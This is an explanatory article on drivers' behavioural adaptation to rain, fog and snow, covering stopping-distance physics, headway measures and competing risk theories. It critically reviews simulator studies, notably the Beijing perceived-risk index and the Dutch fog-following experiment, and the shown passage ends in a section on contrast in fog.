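# How drivers respond to rain, fog and snow, and what it means for judging automated vehicles

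## What bad weather does to driving, and how drivers' responses are measured

Rain, fog and snow shorten the distance a driver can see, and rain and snow also reduce the grip between tyres and road. Most drivers respond by slowing down, leaving more room to the vehicle ahead, or both. Traffic engineers and psychologists call such changes in speed, gap or steering behavioural adaptation. They study it to set speed limits, to build traffic simulations and, lately, to judge automated driving systems, which do all the driving within stated conditions without human supervision. In the United States, nearly 745,000 crashes a year happened in rain, snow, fog or severe crosswinds between 2019 and 2023, about 12 percent of all crashes, according to the Federal Highway Administration's web page *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?*

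### Visibility and friction

Visibility distance is the greatest distance at which a driver can make out an object against its background. Fog droplets scatter light, so contrast fades with distance, and drivers can see tail lamps from much farther away than an unlit obstacle. The friction coefficient, µ, is the ratio of the maximum grip a tyre can exert to the load on it. A car on a road with µ = 0.8 can brake at no more than 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity.

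FHWA lists visibility distance as the only road condition that fog affects. Precipitation affects both visibility and friction, and pavement condition affects friction. Spray from vehicles on wet roads also reduces visibility, according to FHWA's *Collaboration Across the Road Weather Enterprise*.

Visibility often recovers before friction does, because roads stay snowy or wet after the snow or rain has stopped. On a rural road in Norway, *Heavy Vehicle Following Behavior* (Hjelkrem, 2016) recorded 250 vehicles following another on snow-covered road in clear weather, and only 53 while snow was falling. A researcher who sorts journeys into "snow" and "no snow" therefore groups drivers who can see far along a slippery road with drivers who can see very little.

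Hjelkrem summarises typical friction coefficients as 0.80 to 1.00 on a dry road, 0.40 to 0.90 on a wet one, 0.15 to 0.30 on snow and 0.05 to 0.15 on ice. The ranges are wide because friction varies even between roads in the same condition. In *Comparison of standardised roughness measurement methods and friction potential tests*, Müller and Müller collected 2,080 emergency-braking measurements at 32 points on roads in and around Berlin, in all weathers over 14 months. They calculated friction by dividing the car's deceleration under full braking by the acceleration of gravity. Dry asphalt alone gave values from 0.66 to 1.05, and moist or wet asphalt gave considerably lower ones.

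They then compared the braking results with readings from two standard road-testing instruments. Readings from a pendulum that slides a rubber block over the wetted surface were almost unrelated to how well the car braked on a dry road (a correlation of 0.07) and only weakly related on a wet one (0.34). Readings from a truck-mounted measuring wheel correlated more strongly, at 0.61. The mismatch arises partly because friction depends on both the tyre and the road. According to NCHRP, the American cooperative highway research programme, it varies with tread, rubber, inflation pressure, wheel load, speed, surface texture and temperature, as well as with water, slush, snow and ice. Drivers have to guess the combined effect of these factors without an instrument.

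### The distance a car needs to stop

A car at speed *v* covers *v·t* metres during the driver's reaction time *t*, before the brakes act. It then has kinetic energy ½*mv*² to lose, where *m* is its mass. The tyres can exert a force of at most *µmg*, with *g* the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Setting the energy equal to that force times the braking distance gives a braking distance of *v*²/(2*µg*); the mass cancels. The whole stopping distance is

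d = v·t + v²/(2µg)

on a level road, with every wheel braking at the limit of its grip. Friction appears only in the braking term, which grows with the square of speed.

At 100 km/h a car travels 27.8 metres each second. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a round figure chosen for illustration, it covers 42 metres before it begins to slow, whatever the surface. The table uses the midpoint of each of Hjelkrem's friction ranges, which is 0.90 for a dry road, 0.65 for a wet one and 0.225 for snow. Its last column repeats the calculation for both ends of each range. Because of rounding, the sum of the parts can differ from the total by a metre.

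| Road surface | µ (middle of range) | Braking distance | Stopping distance | Stopping distance over Hjelkrem's range of µ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.90 | 44 m | 85 m | 81–91 m |
| Wet | 0.65 | 61 m | 102 m | 85–140 m |
| Snow-covered | 0.225 | 175 m | 216 m | 173–304 m |

Stopping distances in the table's wet row range from the same as on a dry road, where the wet road has good texture, to about 55 metres longer on a poor one. *muSync-GS* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulates braking to make realistic synthetic video of driving in bad weather. In its model, friction falls continuously as the film of water deepens, so grip in rain can vary even on one stretch of asphalt. Stopping distances on ice are far longer than any in the table, and the Norwegian range gives 304 to 828 metres. In tests that NCHRP reviewed, cars braking from about 40 km/h typically took two to three times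 as far to stop on ice as on packed snow.

By the same formula, a driver would have to slow from 100 km/h to about 89 km/h on the wet road, and to about 59 km/h on the snow, to stop within the 85 metres needed on a dry road.

Fog shortens the distance at which a driver can see an obstacle but leaves the car's stopping distance unchanged. With 60 metres of visibility on a dry road, a car can travel at up to about 79 km/h and still stop short of a stationary obstacle. With snow on the road, that speed falls to about 48 km/h. The US National Academies treat visibility below a quarter of a mile, about 400 metres, as a threat to safety. By the same calculations, a car needs much less than that to stop from 100 km/h, even on snow, but a driver may notice an obstacle well after it first becomes visible.

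### Measuring the space between two vehicles

Suppose a car drives at 90 km/h (25 metres per second), 50 metres behind a car that is 4.5 metres long and drives at 72 km/h (20 metres per second). Four quantities describe the pair:

- The following distance is the space between them, 50 metres.
- The time gap is the following distance divided by the follower's speed, 2.0 seconds.
- The time headway is the time between the two front bumpers passing one point. It includes the length of the leading car, so it is 54.5 metres divided by 25 metres per second, or 2.2 seconds.
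- The time-to-collision is the time until impact if both vehicles keep their speeds. The follower gains 5 metres each second, so it is 10 seconds.

Studies use the words "gap" and "headway" loosely, and the choice between measuring in metres and in seconds can reverse a finding. A driver who slows from 25 to 20 metres per second and stays 50 metres back has lengthened the time gap from 2.0 to 2.5 seconds, so this driver has become more careful when measured in seconds but has not changed when measured in metres. Another driver who slows by the same amount but keeps the gap at 2.0 seconds has moved 10 metres closer, which counts as bolder in metres and as no change in seconds.

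Average time headway is also easy to misread, because across all traffic in a lane it is the inverse of flow. At 1,200 vehicles an hour, it is 3 seconds. If a quarter of the drivers stay at home because of snow, it rises to 4 seconds, even if the remaining drivers don't change how they drive.

Time-to-collision is defined only when the following car is faster than the car ahead. Two cars travelling half a second apart at the same speed have no time-to-collision, so researchers disagree about how to interpret a short gap. Hjelkrem cites Vogel (2003), who compared headway with time-to-collision and concluded that a short headway can occur without immediate danger, but a short time-to-collision always means danger. Vogel recommended using headway for enforcement and time-to-collision for judging how safe a particular situation is.

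The gap a driver needs differs from the distance the car needs to stop, because the vehicle ahead also takes time to stop. If both vehicles start at the same speed and brake equally hard, their braking distances are equal, and the follower needs only the distance covered while reacting. At 100 km/h with a 1.5-second reaction time, that is 42 metres on either dry road or snow. A slippery road requires a longer gap if the follower has less grip than the leader, or if the leader may stop abruptly by hitting something. For example, if µ on snow is 0.30 under the leader's tyres and 0.15 under the follower's, the follower needs another 131 metres at that speed. Keeping the same time gap on a snowy road is therefore weaker evidence of recklessness than keeping the same speed.

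Traffic determines whether weather can change a driver's speed. In car-following, the vehicle directly ahead governs the driver's speed, while in free driving the driver chooses it, and traffic engineers call this chosen speed the free-flow speed. No sharp boundary separates the two states, so researchers have to set one. Hjelkrem used about 20 million observations from detectors in Norwegian roads to calculate the average difference in speed between follower and leader at every time gap up to 25 seconds. Followers who are closer than they like tend to drive slightly slower than the leader, and those who are further back than they like tend to drive slightly faster. From this pattern, Hjelkrem put the end of car-following at a gap of 3.9 seconds for cars and 5.8 seconds for trucks. Car drivers neither closed up nor fell back at a gap of 1.1 seconds, which is less than the reaction time in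 the worked example above. A driver at that gap depends on reacting faster than the driver in the example, or on seeing past the car in front.

### Why drivers adapt

The best-known and most disputed theory is risk homeostasis, which the psychologist Gerald Wilde put forward in 1982. In Hjelkrem's summary, each driver has a target level of risk they are willing to take, and continually compares it with the risk they perceive. When snow covers the road, perceived risk rises above the target, and the driver slows down or leaves a larger gap to the vehicle ahead until the two match again. The reverse should also happen, so a driver who feels safer on good winter tyres goes faster. Supporters have mostly used the theory to argue that safety measures achieve nothing unless they lower the target.

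The main objection to risk homeostasis is that no observation could prove it wrong. Researchers cannot observe drivers' target level of risk, and they often infer perceived risk from the behaviour they want to explain. For example, FHWA's *Data Mining and Gap Analysis for Weather Responsive Traffic Management Studies* summarises a test-track study in which drivers on ice kept much longer spacing than they needed and were safer than on dry asphalt. By contrast, SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, concludes from the higher crash risk in bad weather that drivers adjust too little. Risk homeostasis is consistent with both findings if the drivers on the test track overestimated the danger and those on public roads underestimated it.

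In an article that forms part of the thesis, Hjelkrem and Eirin Ryeng accept this criticism and keep only the core of the theory, as an assumption. They assume that the behaviour drivers choose in daylight, on a dry road and without precipitation, reflects their target risk, and they treat any departure from it as a change in perceived risk. This gives a usable measure, but because it assumes the core of Wilde's theory, it cannot also be evidence that he was right.

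Heikki Summala, a Finnish psychologist who first worked on the problem with Risto Näätänen, argued that experienced drivers normally feel no risk, rather than weighing it all the time. Out of habit, they keep a margin of time and space around the car, while haste and other motives push them to drive faster. They feel risk only when the margin becomes too small, and that feeling makes them back off. This account, often called the zero-risk theory, predicts that in bad weather drivers will respond strongly to threats to the margin that they can notice, such as a bank of fog or a twitch of the steering, but only a little to a slippery road that gives no warning.

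The cues drivers use fit this reasonably well. *Friction measurement methods and correlation between road friction and traffic safety* (2001), a research review from the Swedish road research institute VTI, lists the look of the road, the weather, the sound of the tyres and the vehicle's sliding movements. A thin film of ice on dark asphalt provides hardly any of these cues until the car slides. However, Wilde's theory makes the same prediction in that case, because a driver who doesn't notice the ice perceives no added risk.

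In Ray Fuller's task-capability model, drivers regulate difficulty rather than risk. Kashifi (2025), in *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions*, describes difficulty as the balance between the demands of the driving task and the driver's capability at that moment. Driving faster or closer to the vehicle ahead raises the demand because it leaves less time to notice, decide and act. Drivers adjust their speed and distance to keep the difficulty within a range they find acceptable, and may lose control if demand exceeds capability. Bad weather should therefore make them slow down or leave a larger gap, and tired or inexperienced drivers should slow down more because they have less capability to spare.

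Kashifi measures the balance by dividing the time gap a driver wants by the gap the driver has. A driver who wants 2.0 seconds but is travelling 30 metres behind another car at 25 metres per second has a gap of 1.2 seconds, so the ratio is about 1.7. Slowing down or dropping back brings the ratio towards 1. The model also allows for drivers who leave the ratio high, whom Kashifi calls risk-taking. Kashifi fitted the model to recordings of ordinary and distracted driving, so it is not yet known whether it can describe responses to rain or fog.

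In a master's thesis at Delft, *Incorporating Human Factors to Explain the Diving Behaviour under Adverse Weather Conditions*, Kokoris (2021) tried to extend Fuller's model to weather by simulating traffic on a six-kilometre road. Rain made the simulated vehicles less agile and the driving task more demanding, while fog impaired the drivers' eyesight, which led them to misjudge distances. Most of the traffic patterns looked plausible, but one version of rain, in which drivers overestimated distances, produced unrealistic chains of collisions. Kokoris ran each scenario only once, called many of the assumptions speculative, and found no empirical evidence for a central one, the link between task demand and the headway a driver prefers. The thesis shows that Fuller's ideas can be used in a traffic simulation, but it provides only slight evidence that they are true.

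It is also hard to separate risk from difficulty by asking drivers. Kashifi cites work by Kochi and colleagues (2023) in which people's ratings of a situation's difficulty correlated strongly with their ratings of how risky it felt, whatever their driving experience. Inexperienced drivers also tended to underestimate the difficulty, which weakens what looked like Fuller's most distinctive prediction. A novice who doesn't notice that the task has become too hard has no reason to slow down more than anyone else.

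### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers have three main ways of observing drivers in bad weather. One is to use roadside sensors, usually wire loops in the road surface, which record the speed, length and timing of every passing vehicle, and sometimes its weight. The data sets can be very large (one of Hjelkrem's has nearly 21 million observations), and the drivers do not know they are being studied. But a sensor records each vehicle only for an instant and does not identify the driver, so researchers cannot compare how the same person drives in sunshine and in snow. The Norwegian authorities also place their loops mainly on flat, straight stretches, so the data cover few of the bends and hills where grip matters most.

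Researchers also can't control the weather, so they may have few observations of severe conditions. Of the roughly 67,000 following vehicles in the Norwegian weather data, 18 passed in heavy rain and 40 in heavy snow. Bad weather also changes who is on the road. FHWA reports that traffic on main urban roads can fall by 15 to 30 percent in bad conditions, and a study from Alberta in the FHWA literature scan found 1 to 2 percent less traffic for each centimetre of snowfall in mild temperatures. Deciding not to travel is a response to the weather, but road sensors don't record it. If nervous drivers are the most likely to stay at home, measurements of the remaining drivers will understate the average response.

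A naturalistic driving study records volunteers' everyday driving in instrumented cars, without instructions or an experimenter present. It follows the same person through many kinds of weather, so researchers can compare how that person drives in each. It also records how the gap to the vehicle in front continually changes, which a loop in the road cannot do. The equipment is expensive, and the car needs a sensor that measures the distance and speed of the vehicle in front. Volunteers may differ from drivers in general. Researchers cannot control the weather, and a camera can show that a road is white but cannot measure µ. They usually have to infer how dangerous the driver thought the conditions were.

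In a driving simulator, the experimenter controls all of this. Every participant can meet the same fog and the same braking car, and visibility and friction can be set independently. The experimenter can also test situations too dangerous to stage on a road, and can stop and ask how risky they felt. Hjelkrem names cost and validity as the drawbacks. Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so participants may accept speeds and gaps they would refuse in a real car. Validity is probably a bigger problem for friction than for visibility. A screen can hide the road ahead much as fog does, but drivers judge grip partly by the sound of the tyres and the first sideways movement of the car on ice, which are harder to reproduce.

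## Perceived risk in eleven simulated weathers: the Beijing experiment

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Influence of adverse weather on drivers' perceived risk during car following*, tested 31 drivers in eleven kinds of simulated weather, including extremes that road sensors seldom record, and inferred from their driving how risky each had seemed to them. They found that perceived risk mostly rose as the weather got worse, but fell almost to its clear-weather level in the thickest fog. They never asked the drivers how risky the drive felt, so these findings depend on how they converted distances and accelerations into a risk score.

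### The drives

The simulator, at Beijing University of Technology, is a converted car with three large screens in front and one behind. Its cabin does not move, so drivers cannot feel the car start to slide. The simulated road copied about ten kilometres of Beijing's East 2nd Ring Road, an urban expressway with three lanes each way. Chen and colleagues divided it into level stretches, upslopes and downslopes. The slopes had a gentle gradient of 1.3 percent over 230 metres.

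All the participants, 24 men and 7 women, worked for a driving service company. Their average age was 30, and they had been driving for an average of 15.8 years. They would have had to start at about 14, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.

Each participant followed a car that normally drove at 40 km/h. On each type of road, the car sometimes cruised, sometimes sped up to 50 km/h and sometimes slowed to 30 km/h, and the researchers analysed five seconds of driving each time. According to a companion paper, *Assessing the Influence of Adverse Weather on Traffic Flow Characteristics* (Chen, Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which appears to cover the same 31 people, they also followed a car at 70 km/h and drove on a nearly empty road. Participants had to keep their headlights off throughout.

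The researchers set the visibility distance and the intensity of rain or snow. The software set friction based on the intensity, so the researchers could not vary friction on its own. Fog cut visibility to as little as 50 metres and left friction unchanged, while the heaviest snow cut visibility to 100 metres and friction to 20 percent of its value on a dry road. To give the conditions realistic names, the researchers had 30 students match each scene to the official Chinese weather grade it most resembled.

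### From driving data to a risk index

Starting from Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, Chen and colleagues reasoned that a driver who perceives more risk will stay further back and use the pedals more gently. On that basis they chose seven indicators:

- while the lead car cruises, the average following distance, average acceleration and average deceleration of the participant's car;
- while the lead car speeds up, the greatest following distance and the average acceleration;
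- while the lead car slows down, the smallest following distance and the average deceleration.

The researchers treated longer distances, gentler acceleration and gentler deceleration as signs of higher perceived risk. They averaged each indicator over all the drivers for each of 33 conditions (eleven weathers on three types of road).

Because the indicators have different units, they rescaled each one to run from 0 to 1. For an indicator that rises with perceived risk, such as following distance, the rescaled value is

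y = (x − min) / (max − min)

where x is the average in one condition, and min and max are the lowest and highest of the 33 averages. If the averages ran from 15 to 35 metres, for example, a condition with an average of 20 metres would score 0.25. For an indicator that falls as perceived risk rises, the numerator is max − x.

The next step gives each indicator a weight by means of entropy, which in information theory measures how evenly a quantity is spread. Dividing each condition's y by the total of all 33 gives that condition's share, f. The entropy of the indicator is then

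H = −(1 / ln 33) × Σ f ln f

with the sum running over the 33 conditions. H is 1 if all conditions have equal shares, and 0 if a single condition has the whole total. The weight of the indicator is

w = (1 − H) / Σ (1 − H)

where the sum runs over the seven indicators, so the weights add up to 1. Multiplying a condition's seven y values by their weights and adding the results gives its perceived risk index, which lies between 0 and 1.

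Finally, Chen and colleagues used linear regression to split the 33 index values into a constant, an effect of the road and an effect of the weather:

index = 0.461 + road effect + weather effect

The constant stands for a level road in clear weather. The road effect is −0.112 on an upslope and −0.217 on a downslope. The table gives the weather effects and the index each implies on a level road.

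| Simulated weather | Visibility | Friction (% of dry road) | Weather effect | Index on a level road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10,000 m | 100 | 0 | 0.461 |
| Light fog | 1,500 m | 100 | −0.010 | 0.451 |
| Fog | 800 m | 100 | 0.075 | 0.536 |
| Dense fog | 300 m | 100 | 0.110 | 0.571 |
| Heavy dense fog | 50 m | 100 | 0.017 | 0.478 |
| Light rain | 2,000 m | 100 | −0.034 | 0.427 |
| Rain | 800 m | 75 | 0.176 | 0.637 |
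| Heavy rain | 550 m | 60 | 0.156 | 0.617 |
| Extremely heavy rain | 300 m | 45 | 0.146 | 0.607 |
| Snow | 500 m | 45 | 0.149 | 0.610 |
| Extremely heavy snow | 100 m | 20 | 0.318 | 0.779 |

The index has no natural unit. Its end points depend on the lowest and highest averages in this experiment, so leaving out one weather condition could change every value. An index of 0.779 for extremely heavy snow does not mean that drivers thought it 1.7 times as dangerous as clear weather.

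### Which differences are large enough to trust

Light fog and light rain barely change the index. It rises in thicker fog but drops again when visibility is only 50 metres. Chen and colleagues suggest that drivers in such fog stay close to the lead car to keep it in sight. Ordinary rain raises the index sharply, but heavier rain raises it no further, so Chen and colleagues conclude that perceived risk in rain reaches a limit.

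The paper reports these effects without margins of error, but a rough margin can be calculated from the effects and the regression's R² of 0.924, the share of the variation in the index that road and weather together explain. If the 33 averages are treated as independent, the margin for the difference between any two weathers is about ±0.08 at the 95 percent level. By that standard, extremely heavy snow differs from every other weather. The three stronger grades of rain are indistinguishable from one another, which is consistent with a plateau but also with a modest rise or fall. The experiment's most discussed result, for heavy dense fog, is also one of its least certain, because heavy dense fog is indistinguishable from clear weather and its difference from dense fog (0.093) is only just outside the margin.

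The high R² is weak evidence about individual drivers, because averaging over 31 people removes most of the differences between them before the regression. By the same calculation, weather accounts for only about half of the variation in the index, and the type of road accounts for about two fifths.

Some pairs of conditions have the same visibility but different friction, so comparing them crudely tests whether drivers responded to grip. At 800 metres, the effect is 0.075 in fog and 0.176 in rain with three quarters of the dry-road grip. At 300 metres, it is 0.110 in fog and 0.146 in rain with less than half the grip. Drivers were therefore somewhat more careful in rain than in fog at the same visibility, but the extra care did not grow as grip fell. They may have been responding to the sight of rain rather than to how slippery the road was.

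### Caution or perceived risk?

The results on slopes are the first reason to doubt that the index measures perceived risk. In extremely heavy snow on a downslope, the index is 0.562, lower than in ordinary rain on a level road. Drivers are unlikely to have felt safer going downhill in a snowstorm. A simpler explanation is that the car gains speed downhill and closes the gap by itself. Chen and colleagues call the result difficult to explain, and suggest that cars are harder to control on slopes, which leads to closer following and larger accelerations. But if the index is lower because driving is harder, drivers should feel more at risk, if anything.

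Part of the trouble comes from two of the seven indicators, the average acceleration and deceleration behind a cruising car. Neither changed significantly with the weather (p = 0.74 and p = 0.43), though both changed with the type of road. Chen and colleagues still kept them in the index. Rescaling then stretched their variation to the full range from 0 to 1, as it did for indicators that clearly responded to weather. The researchers also infer from the lack of a significant change in acceleration that weather does not affect the perceived risk of following a cruising car. Yet following distance in the same situation grew significantly in bad weather, which by their own rules means that perceived risk rose.

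The weights do not solve this problem, because entropy depends only on how an indicator's values are distributed, not on whether the indicator is related to danger. Suppose one indicator scores 1 in one condition and 0 in the other 32. Its entropy, H, is 0, so 1 − H is 1. A second indicator scores 0 in one condition and 1 in the other 32, so its entropy is 0.991 and 1 − H is 0.009. Both single out exactly one condition, but the first gets about 114 times the weight of the second. Chen and colleagues do not publish the seven weights, so readers cannot check which indicators dominate the index.

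Chen and colleagues also deleted the data wherever the average following distance exceeded 50 metres, a time gap of 4.5 seconds at 40 km/h, because they no longer considered those drivers to be following. This happened particularly in heavy dense fog, extremely heavy rain and extremely heavy snow. The rule makes sense for a study of car-following, but the index counts a long distance as a sign of high perceived risk, so the rule removes the highest scores in the weathers that matter most. They do not report how many runs they deleted. Their significance tests appear to use 996 of a possible 1,023 values for each indicator, so the number was probably small overall. But each weather had only 93 values to begin with, and 27 deletions concentrated in two or three of them could change an average noticeably.

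The companion paper helps show how much this matters. It gives the average time gap that drivers kept on level road across the drives at 40 and 70 km/h, excluding the few metres they leave at a standstill. In extremely heavy snow the gap was 10.9 seconds, or 121 metres even at the lower speed, so the researchers cannot have applied the 50-metre rule there. In fog it was 1.52 seconds at 300 metres' visibility and 1.26 seconds at 50 metres, compared with 0.87 seconds in clear weather. The drop in the thickest fog is therefore probably not just a product of the deletions, although drivers still left more room than in clear weather. The plateau in rain looks weaker, because the gap was 1.67 seconds in rain and 1.45 in heavy rain but 2.31 in extremely heavy rain. These figures also need some caution, because the researchers themselves call some values in the same table odd, and the distance kept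 at a standstill jumps from 1.1 metres in rain to 9.5 in light rain for no obvious reason.

### One slow speed and a black road

At 40 km/h none of the eleven weathers was very dangerous. The previous section's stopping-distance formula, with the same reaction time and dry-road grip, gives a stopping distance of about 24 metres in heavy dense fog, where the driver can see 50 metres. In extremely heavy snow the car needs about 52 metres, and the driver can see 100. The lead car slowed gently, losing 10 km/h over three seconds, which takes about half of the grip available even in that snow. A low index in thick fog may therefore reflect a sensible judgement that following a slow car is safe enough. Chen and colleagues used only this speed because traffic in bad weather is usually slow, and they planned to add other speeds to the analysis.

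The snow had a more obvious flaw. The simulator could show falling snowflakes but not snow on the ground, so the road stayed black while its friction fell to a fifth of normal. Chen and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, since cities like Beijing soon clear their roads and the participants paid no attention to the missing snow. But a cleared road would usually have much more grip than the simulated one. Because the road looked normal and the cabin did not move, the participants had few of the usual cues that grip was poor.

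Their speeds on the nearly empty road fit this explanation. With a limit of 80 km/h, their desired speed averaged 67.9 km/h in clear weather, 53.6 in heavy dense fog and 63.9 in extremely heavy snow. Only the fog figure differed significantly from the rest. By the same formula, a car at the fog speed can stop in about 35 metres, well within the 50 metres of visibility. At the snow speed it needs about 116 metres, but the driver can see only 100. The drivers did notice something in the snow, because they stayed very far behind the lead car, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing a snowstorm from that of feeling a slippery road.

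The companion paper names the use of professional drivers as a possible source of bias. People who drive for a living may keep steadier distances than other drivers or feel less threatened by the same weather, and the experiment had no ordinary drivers for comparison.

### Asking drivers how risky it feels

Researchers can also ask drivers directly how much risk they perceive. According to the literature review in *Model Development for Risk Assessment of Driving on Freeway*, some studies found that drivers' views of the relative danger of different weathers were reasonably consistent with collision data. But a single rating for a whole drive can hide whether the risk felt brief and sharp or mild and constant, as *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) showed for scenes of automated driving. People may also use a rating scale differently.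 *Quantifying the Individual Differences of Driver' Risk Perception* (2022) fitted a risk model to both the reported risk and the driving behaviour of the same drivers, and found that they differed from one another more in the risk they reported than in how they acted. One participant reported very low risk from obstacles half a metre to the side, yet still reacted to them while driving.

Siebert and Wallis (2019), in *How speed and visibility influence preferred headway distances in highly automated driving*, seated 35 students in a simulated car that drove itself behind another vehicle, and had them rate each gap with a lever that ran from uncomfortable to comfortable. At 50 km/h, the shortest time gap that most of them found comfortable was 1.5 seconds in clear weather and 2.5 seconds in fog with 200 metres of visibility. At 100 km/h, the gaps were 1.25 and 1.75 seconds. A driver who kept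 a gap of 1.5 seconds in both weathers would therefore probably be less comfortable in the fog, but an index calculated from following distance would show no change. Passengers may judge a gap differently from drivers, and comfort is not quite the same as perceived risk, although ratings of comfort and risk have correlated strongly in earlier studies of following.

Research since the Beijing experiment has mostly recorded either drivers' behaviour or their reports, but not both. Gu, Wang and Han (2026), in *Study on the Mechanism of Urban Road Car-Following Safety*, recorded the behaviour of 16 drivers in a simulator with a moving cabin as they followed a car whose speed varied between 30 and 50 km/h. Average following distance was 17.8 metres in sunshine, 16.8 in fog with 80 metres of visibility, 19.8 in rain and 21.3 in snow. The difference between fog and sunshine was not significant,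 but drivers kept significantly further back in snow than in either. On average, they accelerated more gently in fog than in sunshine (0.84 against 0.91 metres per second squared). By Chen and colleagues' rules, the shorter distance would mean that perceived risk fell in fog, while the gentler acceleration would mean that it rose. Without ratings from the drivers, we cannot tell which is right.

*Perceived Realism and Risk Awareness in a Browser-Based Snow-Driving Simulation* (2026) surveyed 87 drivers with experience of snow after they had tried a simple simulation in a web browser. How they said they drove in the simulation matched how they said they drove on real snow only to a limited extent. The browser simulation was far cruder than the Beijing simulator, and both accounts came from a questionnaire, so the result is weak evidence of what the drivers would actually do on a snowy road.

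The most direct evidence comes from a study older than the Beijing one, *Why do drivers maintain short headways in fog?* (Saffarian, Happee and de Winter, 2012), in which 27 people followed a car at 80 km/h in a Dutch simulator. At each beep, they marked on a touchscreen how much risk they felt, from 0 to 100 percent. In the fog, the lead car disappeared from view at about 35 metres. When the participants controlled their own speed, their average following distance fell from 59 metres in clear weather to 26 in fog, while the risk they reported rose from 11 to 32 percent. Later in the drive, when the lead car kept changing speed, the distance fell from 81 metres in clear weather to 29 in fog, and reported risk rose from 10 to 57 percent. The participants also moved the accelerator and brake much more in the fog. The Beijing scoring would count the shorter distance as a sign of lower perceived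 risk, and probably the greater pedal use too, but these drivers reported feeling more risk in fog.

One participant driving in fog slowed to about 40 km/h and ended up about 4.5 km behind. He later said he had wanted to be able to stop if an obstacle appeared. Saffarian and colleagues excluded his drive from their analysis, and Chen and colleagues similarly excluded drivers who dropped back more than 50 metres. Excluding such people makes sense in a study of how drivers follow other vehicles, but they may be the ones who take the danger most seriously.

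Chen and colleagues recommend special countermeasures when forecasters expect heavy dense fog, because they take the low index to mean that drivers will not be cautious enough. But if drivers in such fog already feel at risk, as those in the Dutch simulator did, a general warning about danger is unlikely to change much. Road authorities would then first need to know why frightened drivers move closer to the car in front.

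## Why some drivers follow closely in fog

Drivers following a car in thick fog tend either to keep it in sight or to drop back until it disappears. Broughton, Switzer and Scott (2007), in *Car Following Decisions Under Three Visibility Conditions and Two Speeds*, had people in a simulator follow a car at 48 and 81 km/h, in clear weather and in two densities of fog. At the higher speed, the fog split the drivers into these two groups. Those who kept the lead car in sight left shorter time gaps than NHTSA, the American road safety agency, recommends for that speed.

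The average following distance in fog may not describe any driver if some follow closely and others drop back. Suppose visibility is 40 metres, five drivers follow at 25 metres and five at 105. Their average is 65 metres, a distance that none of them chose and from which none could see the lead car. If all ten had followed at 65 metres in clear weather, the average would show no effect of fog.

A single driver can have the same effect. Saffarian and colleagues excluded one man from their Dutch experiment because he drove at half the lead car's speed. He must have been about 1.4 km behind, on average, during the first phase of the drive. Including him would have raised the average following distance in fog from 26 metres to about 80, above the 59 metres in clear weather, even though the other 26 drivers stayed close. The low index in the Beijing experiment's thickest fog has a similar problem,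 because the researchers deleted the longest following distances.

### What drivers gain by staying close

Saffarian and colleagues studied what drivers gain from keeping a short gap. Twenty-two men and five women from a university each drove four seven-minute sessions, two in clear weather and two in fog. In each type of weather, they drove one session normally and only steered in the other, while an automatic controller worked the accelerator and brake. This let the researchers set the gap and observe its effects.

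The lead car drove at 80 km/h while the controller kept the following car at seven different distances behind it, for ten seconds each. The researchers recorded how much risk the participants felt and how fast they turned the steering wheel, a measure of how much they were correcting their course. In fog, participants could not see the lead car at the two longest distances.

| Following distance | Felt risk, clear | Felt risk, fog | Steering, clear (degrees per second) | Steering, fog (degrees per second) |
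|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 69% | 72% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 16 m | 39% | 47% | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 21 m | 36% | 42% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 26 m | 20% | 28% | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 31 m | 23% | 31% | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 81 m | 8% | 38% | 0.52 | 1.09 |
| 161 m | 5% | 38% | 0.79 | 1.49 |

In clear weather, participants felt almost no risk at long following distances. In fog, they felt the least risk at 26 metres and more once the lead car was out of sight. When they controlled their own speed in fog, they also followed at 26 metres on average, and their distances varied much less from person to person than in clear weather (a standard deviation of 5 metres, against 47).

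The rise in felt risk from 28 to 38 percent is only borderline significant (p = 0.048 at 81 metres and 0.053 at 161). The evidence for a gap between fog and clear weather at those distances is much stronger. Participants felt more at risk 21 metres behind a visible car than 81 metres behind one they could not see. Felt risk can therefore explain why drivers stay just within sight of the car ahead, but not why anyone would follow more closely.

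The steering results are clearer. In fog, participants turned the wheel about twice as fast when they were 161 metres behind the lead car as when they were 21 metres behind it. In clear weather, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Saffarian and colleagues conclude that drivers who can see the lead car use it as a guide and so need fewer steering corrections.

They also say that following closely improves control of the car, but the evidence for better lane-keeping is weaker. Participants swerved least when driving normally in fog, where the standard deviation of their lane position was 0.26 metres, compared with 0.30 in clear weather. But the paper gives this figure for whole sessions, not for each following distance. Participants also rated normal driving as much more mentally demanding in fog than in clear weather (51 against 27 percent), so they may have kept their lane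 better simply because they were trying harder.

The lead car was probably more useful in the simulation than it would be on a real road. It always drove exactly along the middle of its lane, on a straight motorway without other traffic. It also had no visible lights in the fog, so drivers lost sight of it as soon as its outline faded. Every participant was tested at the seven distances in the same order, ending with 161 metres, so tiredness or practice could have affected the result at that distance. Saffarian and colleagues also cite a small 1991 simulator study by Malaterre, Hary and Quéré, which found no significant difference between steering in fog with a lead car and without one.

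Drivers may also find a car ahead reassuring in itself. In a survey of 1,773 drivers that Saffarian and colleagues cite, 65 percent said they usually found it reassuring to see the tail lights of the car in front. Experienced drivers interviewed for *Effect of Imitation Phenomenon on Two-Lane Traffic Safety in Fog Weather* (Tan, Gong and Qin, 2019) said that driving alone in fog was often very difficult, and some drivers chose to travel alongside a car in the next lane to feel less anxious. In a related simulator experiment, drivers in fog went faster than on an empty road when cars in the next lane were doing 60 km/h, and slower when those cars were doing 20 km/h. They may have wanted company, or assumed that the other drivers knew what speed was safe.

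### Noticing sooner that the lead car is braking

Following closely may also help drivers see what the lead car is doing. In fog, the contrast between a dark car and its background falls with distance roughly as

C = e^(−3d/V)

where d is the distance to the car and V is the visibility distance, taken here as the distance at which contrast has fallen to 5 percent. With a visibility distance of 32 metres, a car 16 metres away has a contrast of 22 percent. At 64 metres it has 0.25 percent, and only its lights can be seen.

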